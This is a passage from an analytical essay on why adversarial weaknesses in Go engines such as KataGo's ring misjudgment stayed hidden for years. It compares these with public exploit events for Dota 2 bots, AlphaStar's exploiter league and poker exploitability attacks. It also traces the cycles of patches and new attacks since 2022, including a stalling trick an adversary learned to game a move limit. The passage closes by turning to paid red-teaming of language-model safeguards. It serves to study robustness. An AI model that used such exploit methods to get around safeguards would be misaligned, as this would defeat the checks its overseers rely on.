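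The match is still weak evidence that deference makes players avoid fights. A player who starts 18 points ahead should simplify the game against a strong opponent, whatever that opponent's reputation. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and could not search during Shin Jin-seo's turns, while he had five hours. Its play under these limits is little evidence of how the same engine would play with a large search.

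### Players who looked for errors, and players who had no need to

Go players never deferred to engines completely. In the professional games that supplied most of KataGo's extra training positions, people did find better moves than the engine's. In commentaries on his championship games, Shin Jin-seo has pointed to a move that KataGo recommends, called it an error and shown the move he believes is correct. Members of a computer Go group on Discord collect positions that KataGo misreads, and Morse says they are excited to receive new ones.

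In August 2020 a reader called kyyni, commenting on antti's essay, suggested that self-play might have locked engines into a preference for starting in the corners, since corner territory is the easiest thing to learn first. Wu replied that training uses the actual result of each game, so an engine that overvalued corners would lose games and learn from them, even if the harm appeared 100 moves later. KataGo also preferred the same corner points on boards as small as 10 by 10, where good central openings should be easier to find.

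Wu's argument is strong for openings, because every game has one and the two sides can end up with different advantages. It works less well for rings, which rarely formed and which neither side tried to capture in self-play. Kyyni sensibly asked whether the engines' judgment could be systematically wrong, but focused on openings, where it was probably right.

In the same comments, Wu, who created KataGo, encouraged players to be more independent. He wrote that engines often dismiss opening moves that turn out to be only a percent or two worse once somebody plays them. He argued that a move a player understands may be better for that player than the engine's choice. His advice was about which good moves to play, not how to beat KataGo.

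Most users had little reason to investigate further. One player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* estimated that an old, small version of KataGo caught 95 to 99 percent of their mistakes with fewer than ten playouts per move, and considered it more reliable than a high dan amateur. Wu agreed that the smaller networks should be fine for kyu players and low to middle dan players, apart from some openings and rare tactics. An error about vulnerable rings hardly matters to someone who wants to stop losing groups to ordinary opponents, so trusting the engine is a sensible use of their time.

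Players may leave an engine untested even if they don't trust it. Morse, for example, knows about the ring exploit and is sure that many other patterns fool KataGo. But he sees little purpose in hunting for them, calls it "kind of rude", and expects that developers would train the engine on whatever anyone found. He said this in 2026, after the exploit had made such flaws famous, but other players may well have felt the same way before 2022.

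The July match is a small test of whether money changes this. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo won 250 million won, about $170,000, plus a car. According to Morse, the ring exploit played no part in Shin's wins. The familiar version would no longer have worked by then, and Morse thought using it would have been "lame" because spectators wanted a real game. A prize for winning may not motivate players to look for tricks if the audience would think less of a victory that depended on one.

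### Experiments on trust in algorithms

Research on algorithmic advice does not simply show that people defer to it. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Choi and colleagues, reviews work on algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues for the tendency to distrust or avoid algorithms. According to the review, people may undervalue an algorithm even after seeing evidence that it performs better. Aversion is stronger among people who dislike risk, know the technology less well or can't see how the algorithm works. Allen and Choudhury found in 2022 that senior professionals were more reluctant than younger colleagues to accept algorithmic advice.

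That evidence suggests that experienced Go players would resist engines. The greater improvement among young professionals is consistent with this, but the strongest players quickly converged on engine openings. Go differs from many workplaces because an engine's superiority is easy to demonstrate. A professional who doubts it can play the engine and lose within the hour, and rivals who study with the engine will gain an advantage over anyone who refuses. Short experiments in which people receive an unfamiliar forecast may therefore understate how much experts trust an engine they have used daily for years.

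Accepting an engine's advice is also different from failing to check it. One player might reject a move as unsuited to his or her style without testing the engine's evaluation, while another might adopt the move after trying for hours to refute it. Experiments that measure only how often people follow advice count the second player as deferential and the first as independent, although the second did far more to expose a possible flaw. None of the studies of Go players randomly varied an engine's reputation or past accuracy and then measured checking, so they can't show that a strong record made players check less.

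Choi and colleagues cite work by Gaessler and Piezunka on chess computers, which became available to players in Western Europe from 1977 and in the Soviet Union from 1989. These machines were still weaker than the best players, who could use them as sparring partners. Go engines, by contrast, could already beat every professional by the time most players had an open one to study with. Players had little time to get used to looking for the engine's weaknesses before they began learning from it.

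### How strong the case is, and how to test it

There is good evidence that players treated engines' evaluations as a standard for opening play. The evidence that this stopped them from trying to refute the engines is much weaker, consisting of teachers' observations, a journalist's description and a few remarks by players. Deference probably made some people less likely to attack a ring of stones or to believe their own doubts. But much of the failure to search for blind spots can be explained without deference, because people who used engines to learn gained nothing by finding ways to beat them. Deference is a plausible contributor to the delay, but the known evidence doesn't establish it as a main cause.

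An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train a network with a hidden misjudgment that is easy to demonstrate once a player tries the right moves. The misjudgment should not involve rings, because so many players now know about them. Dan players would then study a set of positions with this network. The researchers would truthfully tell half of them that it beats professionals, and give the rest only a neutral name for it. Within each half, some players would get a reward for every error they proved. The researchers would record how many variations each player tried against the network's advice and whether they found the flaw.

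The number of players per group needed to compare two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If 40 percent of players found the flaw in the engine with a neutral name and 20 percent found it in the famous one, each group would need 79 players, or 316 in all. Testing whether the reward helps more in one condition than in the other would take considerably more.

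If knowing about the engine's victories was enough to make players try fewer variations, that would be direct evidence of deference. If players hardly tested either engine without a reward but tested both thoroughly with one, incentives would be the better explanation. Players who knew of the victories might also test the engine just as often but stay closer to the moves it recommended, which the records of tried moves would show.

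## Dota 2, StarCraft and poker: what happened when people tried to break the machine

In 2017 and 2019, OpenAI invited the public to beat its programs for the video game Dota 2 in any way they could. Nobody is known to have issued a comparable public invitation for a superhuman Go engine before November 2022. StarCraft and poker programs also faced deliberate attacks, but from their own developers and researchers.

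### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base, and towers defend the route. Some tournaments also feature one-on-one matches, and OpenAI built a bot for these. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned from scratch by self-play and did not use tree search.

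OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its bot's games against six professionals and former professionals that August, during the week of The International, the game's biggest tournament. The bot played 30 games over five days and lost three. The first four opponents all thought that Sumail, the top one-on-one player, would work out how to beat it. Sumail lost 6–0 and called the bot "unbeatable", although he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

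The remaining loss happened because the professional Pajkatt bought a magic wand, a healing item, early in the game. The bot was very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone who bought the wand so early. Pajkatt lured it into a fight that it predicted it would win, then healed. OpenAI added the early purchase to the bot's training.

On 11 August the bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, on the main stage. Valve, the game's publisher, then offered 50 sets of cosmetic items to anyone at the venue who could beat it, and players had claimed them all by the end of the night, as htxt.co.za (2017) reported. The winners were not professionals, according to Dot Esports. OpenAI counted more than 1,000 games at the venue and sorted the successful exploits into three types:

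- **Creep pulling.** The player repeatedly got the bot's creeps to give chase as soon as they appeared. Dozens of them ended up following the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- **A fast start.** Two cheap items made the player faster than the bot and allowed a quick first kill. The player then needed only one more kill to win.
- **An early burst of attacks.** Several highly rated players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five area attacks in quick succession, which takes a lot of skill.

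Some odd tactics failed, such as one player's attempt to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the units that carry items.

The amateurs were probably no better than the professionals at beating the bot. If 1,000 games produced about 50 wins, they won one game in 20, while the professionals had won three in 30. The comparison is rough because OpenAI did not publish the number of wins at the venue and the bot improved during the week. But it suggests that the event succeeded mainly because it produced many more games, played by people willing to try anything, even after Sumail's verdict the day before.

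### OpenAI Five

OpenAI then built a system for the full game, OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Two days later OpenAI (2019) announced that anyone could play it online for a long weekend, to test how far people could exploit it. The company said it had known that clever strategies would beat the one-on-one bot, but did not know whether they would beat OpenAI Five. The announcement promised a public leaderboard and mentioned no prizes.

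The event, called Arena, was open for 78 hours. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 percent of them. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Human teams won 42, or 1 percent, of the 4,117 games they finished.

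GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that the first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations that they cheated.

Twenty-nine teams won at least once, and one won ten games. The other 28 shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three games in a row, but this doesn't fit the totals, since it would leave only 23 wins for the remaining 25 teams.

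Luck cannot explain the ten wins, which ONE Esports describes as a streak. At the overall win rate of 0.6 percent, the chance of winning ten particular games in a row is less than one in a billion billion. The team avoided large fights, attacked along separate routes and stopped enemy creeps before they reached its base. It also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled poorly, to attack buildings and escape. Once the central building of OpenAI Five's base was exposed, the team destroyed it quickly with items bought for the purpose, and OpenAI Five reacted too slowly to defend it.

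This was a repeatable way to win, and a team was using it before the 78 hours were over. Other players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord, but few teams won even twice. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found the easy exploits that defeat hand-programmed bots. He could be right despite the ten wins if the method required a strong, well-coordinated team. Teams also had little time to learn it.

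### AlphaStar and its exploiters

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. Simple tricks worked well against earlier programs. *TStarBots* (2018) describes one that beat all of the game's built-in opponents but lost consistently once a person worked out that it tended to rush early with cheap units.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. One of them, MaNa, won a live game the following month against a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The prototype had trained for only seven days, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the win to an obvious failure in how the program managed its units, which MaNa exploited.

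For the final version, DeepMind made the search for weaknesses part of the training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of agents that trained together for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learned to beat everyone. Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, in a repeating cycle:

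1. An exploiter starts as a network that imitates human players.
2. It plays against the main agents. If it wins less than 20 percent of the time, it also practises against their earlier versions.
3. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or its time runs out, the training program saves a frozen copy in the league.
4. The exploiter returns to its starting network and begins again.

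Six further agents, the league exploiters, looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. The main agents then practised against the saved copies. In about half of a main agent's games, the training program chose a past opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − w(B))^p

where w(B) is the main agent's win rate against B and p is a constant. If p is 2, for example, the main agent meets an opponent that it beats 30 percent of the time 49 times as often as one that it beats 90 percent of the time. The more a weakness costs, the more practice it gets. KataGo's ordinary self-play had no such mechanism, so dangerous rings stayed rare in training however badly the engine misjudged them.

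Vinyals and colleagues do not list what the exploiters found, but they report that exploiters quickly tried many different mixtures of units and became less successful as the main agents improved. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Many of the exploiters' strategies were narrow. The researchers counted around three million cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The Go adversary was just as specialised, beating KataGo but losing to novices.

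Weaknesses may have remained even though the exploiters succeeded less often. Every exploiter began by imitating people, and training penalised agents for departing from human play. This helped them explore a very complicated game but kept their search close to familiar strategies, a constraint the Go adversary did not have.

DeepMind next tested AlphaStar on the game's public ladder in Europe, where it ranked above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 players. The final version played 90 games, 30 with each race. Players could opt in to the experiment but did not know when they were facing AlphaStar. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explains that DeepMind wanted opponents to use their usual mix of strategies. An earlier round of tests ended early because AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games.

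Anonymous games are a fair way to measure strength, but they prevent people from learning an opponent's habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. DeepMind had also kept AlphaGo's Master version anonymous during its online games. When DeepMind announced the final version of AlphaStar in October, in *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. The AI researcher Dave Churchill told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't encountered before. No public event like Arena tested either opinion.

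### The poker test

Poker researchers, by contrast, already treated exploitability as a measure of quality, and for a simpler form of the game they could calculate it exactly. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is far too large for that. Each player holds two private cards and bets in four rounds while five shared cards appear. Because players can bet almost any amount, the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

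The best poker programs of 2016 solved a smaller version of the game in advance. They grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, and translated the real game into the smaller one as they played. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four such programs with a simple attacker that could look up how the program would play every possible hand.

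The attacker starts by treating all private hands that the program could hold as equally likely. After each action, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. It then assumes that nobody will bet again after its next action and calculates its chance of winning from all the shared cards that could still come. When there is no bet to match, the value of betting an amount a is

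f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a]

Here P is the pot, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. With a pot of 10, a bet of 10, f = 0.5 and w = 0.4, the bet is worth 6. Checking, which means staying in without betting, would be worth 5 if the attacker had a 50 percent chance of winning against all the hands the program might hold. The attacker picks the action with the highest value, without searching any further ahead.

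The table shows each program's largest loss across the versions of the attack, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| Program | Loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Slumbot finished second in the 2016 computer poker championship, losing to the winner by about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand. But it lost more to the simple attacker than it would have by folding every hand. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the championship but held up better against the attacker, so results between programs did not predict which was harder to exploit. The championship winner was not tested because its developers could not take part before the deadline.

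Lisý and Bowling's attack needed little computing power. Its slowest version took up to eight hours per 1,000 hands, and one 24-core machine could run at least ten such batches at once, so 100,000 hands would take at most about 80 hours.

The attack worked best when the attacker waited to bet. Hyperborean 2013 lost 619 thousandths of a big blind per hand when the attacker could bet from the start, and 5,062 when the attacker only checked or called for the first two rounds. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the way the programs grouped hands, whereas *Search in Imperfect Information Games* attributes them to the way the programs translated bets.

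### Why the poker attack did not carry over to Go

The attacker in poker can estimate the value of a hand by dealing out the remaining cards. Go has no equally simple calculation for an unfinished position, so a shallow search needs another way to evaluate the board. The best option available was the engine's own value network, which evaluated rings incorrectly. Poker also hides information, so an attacker that knows the program's strategy can infer which cards it probably holds. An attacker can't gain this advantage in Go because both players already see the whole board.

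The delay before the reward matters too. In poker, a well-chosen bet can earn money at once, and small gains add up over thousands of hands. In Go, surrounding a ring took more than a hundred moves, and most of them looked bad until the capture, so a program that looks only one move ahead would reject them.

Timbers and colleagues therefore replaced the poker calculation with a learned network and a deeper search. Michael Bowling worked on both projects, which appeared three years and four months apart. Timbers's team tested both methods against simple poker strategies. Against random play, the learned attacker achieved 98.9 percent of the best possible winnings and the simple one 64.6 percent. Against a player who always called, the simple attacker did better, with 99.1 percent to 69, because its assumption about the opponent was exactly right.

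A failed attack is also weak evidence that a program is safe. Lisý and Bowling tested another poker program that did not group hands but knew only a few bet sizes. When the attacker used the same sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a perfect opponent would have won 90. When it used other sizes, the attacker won 2,403. Someone who had run only the first test could have mistaken the program for a very strong one.

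### What the comparison says about incentives

| System | Access | Reward | Known attempts | Length of a game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot | Play at the venue | 50 cosmetic sets | Over 1,000 games | Minutes | All prizes won in a day |
| OpenAI Five | Play online for 78 hours | Leaderboard | 7,257 games by 3,193 teams | About 45 minutes | One team won ten games |
| AlphaStar on the ladder | Anonymous games | Usual rating points | 90 games by the final version | About 10 minutes | Exploitability not tested |
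| Poker programs | Look up the strategy for any hand | Research publication | One team of two | Up to four betting rounds | All four lost heavily |
| Open Go engines | Run a copy | Little | Unknown | Typically 150 moves | Ring exploit after 4 years 7 months |

Go players had better access than the Dota players, who could only play against the bots, so access alone did not lead to quick discovery. The Dota players also did not need large rewards. Cosmetic items were enough in 2017, and a leaderboard and the chance to beat a famous system attracted thousands of teams in 2019. An explicit invitation may matter more than the value of the prize, because players then know that strange tactics count, and many players try at the same time.

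Offering money without that kind of event was less successful in Go. Four professionals who were offered a bonus for beating ELF OpenGo found no exploit in their 20 games. The professionals who faced the Dota bot also played few games, but they won three. The difference may therefore be due to the games and programs as much as the incentives.

Dota's one-on-one format makes flaws much easier to stumble on than they are in Go. Two kills win the match, so a trick that produces one kill gets the player halfway to winning within minutes, and the player can see that it worked and try it again. In Go, a player can carry out most of the ring exploit correctly and still be losing badly, with no sign of progress. The one-on-one Dota bot also lacked the tree search that protects Go engines from shallow tricks, and OpenAI had started training it only months earlier.

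The earlier estimate of accidental discovery shows how much this matters. With its middle values, an engine builds a vulnerable ring in 0.01 percent of ordinary games, and the opponent captures it 5 percent of the time. A Go event as large as Arena would then produce

7,257 × 0.0001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 captures

If the invitation led players to try strange shapes, so that rings arose in 1 percent of games and players captured a fifth of them, the expected number would rise to about 15. These figures are guesses, but they show that a prize for ordinary wins would probably have achieved little unless it changed how people played.

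An invitation and a small reward can produce thousands of attempts to beat a program within days, even when a top player has just called it unbeatable. Go engines never faced such an effort, which plausibly lengthened the delay in finding their blind spots. It is unclear by how much, because no two of these cases differ only in their incentives. Go's own history suggests that how deeply a flaw was hidden also mattered. The hope of a higher server rank was probably enough to make someone find a way to trick bots into passing early, but it is not known to have led anyone to the ring exploit.

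## Patches and new attacks since December 2022

KataGo began training on ring positions about two weeks after players first heard of the exploit. If flaws went unfound before 2022 mainly because too few people were looking, new ones should have turned up quickly once everyone knew engines had them. New winning attacks did follow each patch within months, but nearly all were variants of the ring exploit, and most came from the researchers who had found it.

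### The first patch

David Wu wrote the first ring positions for KataGo's training by hand, basing them on the adversary's strategy. According to Tseng and colleagues, he later added positions from other ring configurations that online players had found. Even with these additions, well under 1 percent of self-play games started from ring positions.

The patch worked well against the original adversary. FAR AI's page *Early adversarial training* reports that a network released in May 2023 beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 percent) without search. With search, the patched networks stopped losing to it.

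Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the May 2023 network for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, about half as many as the original training. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still attacked a ring, but now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. KataGo had apparently learned to evaluate rings like the ones in its training better than rings in general.

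### The gift attack

Tseng's team next attacked a network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. To encourage new strategies, the team started one training run from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. That run produced what the team calls the gift attack.

The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary has a group that is dead because it has only one secure eye. It sets up a shape beside the group, and then:

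1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, so that the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones.
3. KataGo would normally recapture one stone, but this would restore the position from before its gift, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, and its dead group comes back to life.

KataGo gains nothing by offering the two stones, even without the superko rule. In a sample game on FAR AI's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It made its first gift at move 206, which was harmless. Gifts at moves 344 and 366 each revived a group, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

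The adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, after 1,697 GPU-days of training on top of the early version. It did much worse against heavier search, because the mistake lasts only two or three moves and a deeper search finds it.

Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when the superko rule did. The same shape occurs in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless, and the rule almost never affects the best move. The network therefore seems to have missed a rare exception, even though one of its inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudged positions from the gift attack, so the flaw existed before anyone looked for it.

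During training, the adversary nearly settled on a useless trick instead. It prolonged games with endless recaptures until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59 percent of games ended this way. The team began counting these games as losses for the adversary, which cut the figure to 22 percent. They then penalized them more than any normal loss, which stopped the stalling.

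### Two more ring attacks

Tseng's team also attacked the December 2023 network by training the mid-2023 adversary further. They called this the continuous attack because they kept switching to KataGo's latest network from August to December. After 1,098 more GPU-days, the adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects KataGo's ring training had left fewer weaknesses, so only a narrow version of the attack worked reliably.

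In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to KataGo's training. By May the continuous attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. KataGo adapted to both attacks faster than it had adapted to the original exploit.

The team then resumed training the mid-2023 adversary, this time against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, this produced the big attack, which they named for its large, elongated ring. It won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. The team stopped the run while the win rate was still rising because games against a heavily searching opponent had come to require a lot of compute.

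At the 2022 rental prices given earlier, 293 GPU-days would have cost roughly $3,000 to $10,000. That price applies only if the attacker already has an adversary to start from. Including earlier training, the big attack took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9 percent of the computation used to train the network it beat.

The patches gave KataGo some protection, since none of the later attacks matched the original adversary's 97 percent win rate at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous attack took longer partly because its training schedule was long and partly because it happened to settle on a narrow shape that was hard to improve, so the difference doesn't show that KataGo became easier to attack with each patch.

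### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu could devote only a small part of training to rings without risking KataGo's ordinary strength. Tseng's team tried a more aggressive defence on their own copy of the 2022 network. They repeated a two-step cycle nine times:

1. They froze the latest adversary and trained KataGo to beat it. About 18 percent of the games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play.
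2. They froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

Each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary still won 59 percent of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. FAR AI's summary *Beyond the Board* concludes that the protection did not carry over to adversaries the network had not trained against.

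The nine rounds of defence against known weaknesses took 282 GPU-days, while the attacks used to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as many. The defence made the engine weaker at ordinary Go. The unmodified network won 66 percent of its games against the final version at 4,096 visits.

The team also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions.

| Adversary | Starting point | Extra GPU-days | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
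|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Early adversary, before it attacked rings | 1,237 | 81% | 4% |
| Stall | Finished original adversary | 211 | 91% | 5% |

The atari adversary is named after the Go term for a stone or group one move from capture, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. The stall adversary passes on its first few turns. Both adversaries attack rings of stones and nearly stopped winning at 4,096 visits, so the repeated training made the engine harder to beat when it searched more. But the ninth adversary's results show that the engine still had weaknesses at high visit counts.

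In another experiment, the team initialised an adversary with the KataGo network it was supposed to beat. The adversary's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other runs had shown clear progress. A network that plays Go well seems to be a poor starting point for training an attacker, although the team cannot rule out that this run would have improved later.

### Changing the network

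The ring adversary that beat Tseng's transformer engine had trained against it for 409 GPU-days. The weakness appeared early in the engine's training and showed no sign of shrinking as the engine got stronger. The same adversary also beat a small convolutional engine that the team had trained for comparison, so the weakness was not specific to transformers. The convolutional engine became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

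The mixed network built by Ju and colleagues lost far fewer games than their convolutional network, and its mean squared error on ring positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional one. But those games used openings from the original adversary, so the results probably overstate how well the mixed network would resist a new attack. KataGo's May 2023 network did even better against the original adversary, but it lost nearly half its games after the adversary trained against it.

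### One family of flaws

All nine adversaries from the repeated training attacked rings of stones. One put a small living group inside the ring, and another put a very large group there. Later ones used groups with stones that both sides could keep recapturing, or a small diamond shape. A person who knows how to stop one version would almost certainly know how to stop them all, usually by capturing the inner group in time. KataGo had to relearn much of the defense for each version.

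Wu sees most of the new attacks as one very large family. A ring can be large or small and have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. The groups can have different numbers of liberties, share some of them, or depend on repeated recaptures. An adversary that finds one weak combination gains little by searching for others, so Wu thinks it matters little which one it finds.

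A rough calculation shows why adding examples by hand is slow. Eight features with three possible values each give

3⁸ = 6,561 combinations

KataGo's volunteers were producing about 133,000 training games a week in July 2026. If 0.3 percent of those games, or about 400 a week, started from rings, it would take 16 weeks to cover every combination once. The network does not need to train on every combination because it can apply some of what it learns to similar positions, but the attacks show that it often does not do this well enough.

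Tseng and colleagues agree that the defences generalise poorly, but they are more hopeful about a fix. KataGo learned to beat any fixed attack with little compute, so they suggest that training it on a large and varied enough set of attacks might protect it fully. That would require a much faster way to produce attacks. They also suggest training a population of players with different strategies, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, or updating the engine while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Wu expects more examples to fix most cases but not all.

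Nobody has tested a collection large enough to settle this. Nine rounds were too few, and the adversaries in them all descended from the original one, so they probably covered only part of the family of attacks.

### Attacks that a person could copy

Kellin Pelrine learned to carry out all three attacks on the December 2023 network by hand.

| Attack | Date of the winning game | KataGo's visits | Failed attempts |
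|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 10 March 2024 | 1 | Several, including some at 256 and 512 visits |
| Continuous | 19 May 2024 | 512 | More than 20 attempts at first |
| Big | 4 July 2024 | 4,096 | 2 |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits or more. By that estimate, Pelrine's two ring wins came against superhuman settings, but his gift win did not. When he tried the gift attack at higher visits, he set up the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the stones. He suspects that it does so only when the values of moves elsewhere on the board are balanced so precisely that a person would struggle to arrange it.

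In the continuous attack, the hard part was instead capturing the ring. In several attempts, Pelrine built and surrounded it, but KataGo responded to the danger in time. In the winning game, his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off valuable stones at its edge. KataGo let him capture those stones, then played elsewhere instead of saving the ring.

The big attack was easier to learn, and Pelrine won with it on his third try by making a large ring with an eye and giving his surrounding groups plenty of liberties. The engine used eight times as many visits as in his win with the continuous attack. But each attack has only one published win by hand against this network, so these games don't show how often a person would succeed. Pelrine was also a very strong amateur who had studied the adversaries' games.

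### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's networks have changed a great deal since Tseng's tests. In May 2024, KataGo's training site announced a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng's team did not attack because they would have had to update their modified copy of KataGo's software. By July 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games. The strongest rated network in the main run came from a contributor called hzy and the company ZhiziGo, who released it in April 2026.

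KataGo also adopted transformers. Its May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, added experimental support for training them. Transformer networks for general use followed that summer. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. By late August, KaTrain, a program for playing and studying with KataGo, included version 1.18.1 of the engine.

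The ZhiziGo network and KataGo's transformers are not known to have been tested against rings. Even if they misread ordinary fights less often, they could still be weak against a new adversary, and Tseng's much smaller transformer shows that using a transformer does not by itself remove such a weakness. The KataGo release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 list no defence made specifically for rings, but they might not mention one, since Wu's patches work by changing the training positions.

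An experimental KataGo feature from October 2025 may help people who study such positions. If a user steps through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had missed, then returns to an earlier position, the search becomes far more likely to find that move. The feature, which was off by default at release, could help a game review show some dangers earlier, but only if someone explores the right variation first.

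In an interview that Go Magic published on 23 March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judged the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because a large enough ring with the right combination of features could still make KataGo fail. Wu may have said this well before March 2026, since the interviewer thought the original research had come out "a year or two ago".

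An amateur who follows the 2022 recipe would therefore probably fail against a current KataGo network. The recipe should still work against an old copy of KataGo or ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's win in July 2024 is the latest known win by hand against a patched KataGo network, and that network was already seven months old. Nobody knows whether a strong amateur could beat a 2026 network by learning a new variant, but past results give little reason to rule it out.

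### How the new delays compare with the original one

The table compares the original delay with the time between each patch and the next successful attack. Most of these times are upper limits, because they end on the first date the attack is known to have existed. The computation excludes the training of any earlier adversary the attackers started from.

| Starting event | Next successful attack | Time | GPU-days | Win rate |
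|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo released, May 2018 | Original ring exploit, November 2022 | 55 months | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| First ring positions, December 2022 | Retrained adversary, mid-2023 | Up to 7 months | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 |
| The same patch after a year of training | Gift attack, by February 2024 | Up to 14 months | 1,697 | 91% at 512 |
| The same patch after a year of training | Continuous attack, by February 2024 | Up to 14 months | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 |
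| More positions added, February 2024 | Big attack, by July 2024 | Up to 5 months | 293 | 75% at 4,096 |

The longest of the later delays was about a quarter of the original one. This supports the view that the flaw stayed hidden for so long largely because hardly anyone seriously looked for it. After 2022, a team with a working method attacked each patched network and succeeded every time.

The comparison also exaggerates how much it mattered that people were searching for flaws. Tseng's team started with working code, previously trained adversaries and good reason to expect a flaw. Before 2022, an attacker would have had to build the method and pay for a long training run without knowing whether it would succeed. Tools, expectations and the reward for success all changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from the shorter delays which change mattered most.

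The gift attack is a better test of how easy it is to find a new flaw, because its adversary was trained from a version that did not attack rings. Training took 1,861 GPU-days in total, 16 percent fewer than for the original adversary. But the gift attack works poorly against heavy search. The atari adversary, which started from the same version, ended up attacking rings again. No attack published since 2022 both exploits a flaw unrelated to rings and works as well against heavy search as the original did. Such a flaw may not exist, or finding it may take more varied attempts than one small group has made.

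Players online found ring configurations that Wu could use in training without needing a new adversary, which suggests that people also search better when they know where to look. Before November 2022, at least one person had noticed that engines misjudged rings, but there is no sign that a community was collecting variations. Finding more examples of a known weakness is much easier than turning it into a win for the first time, so the online examples are better evidence of people's search habits than of whether they could have found the whole exploit unaided.

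## Testing language models and software with strong reputations

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies paid outsiders to break the safeguards on their language models, and security researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. People expect language models to have weaknesses and usually find them within hours or days. The PHP flaws survived more than a decade of wide use, although criminals had far more to gain from them than anyone had from beating KataGo.

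### Anthropic's private and public tests

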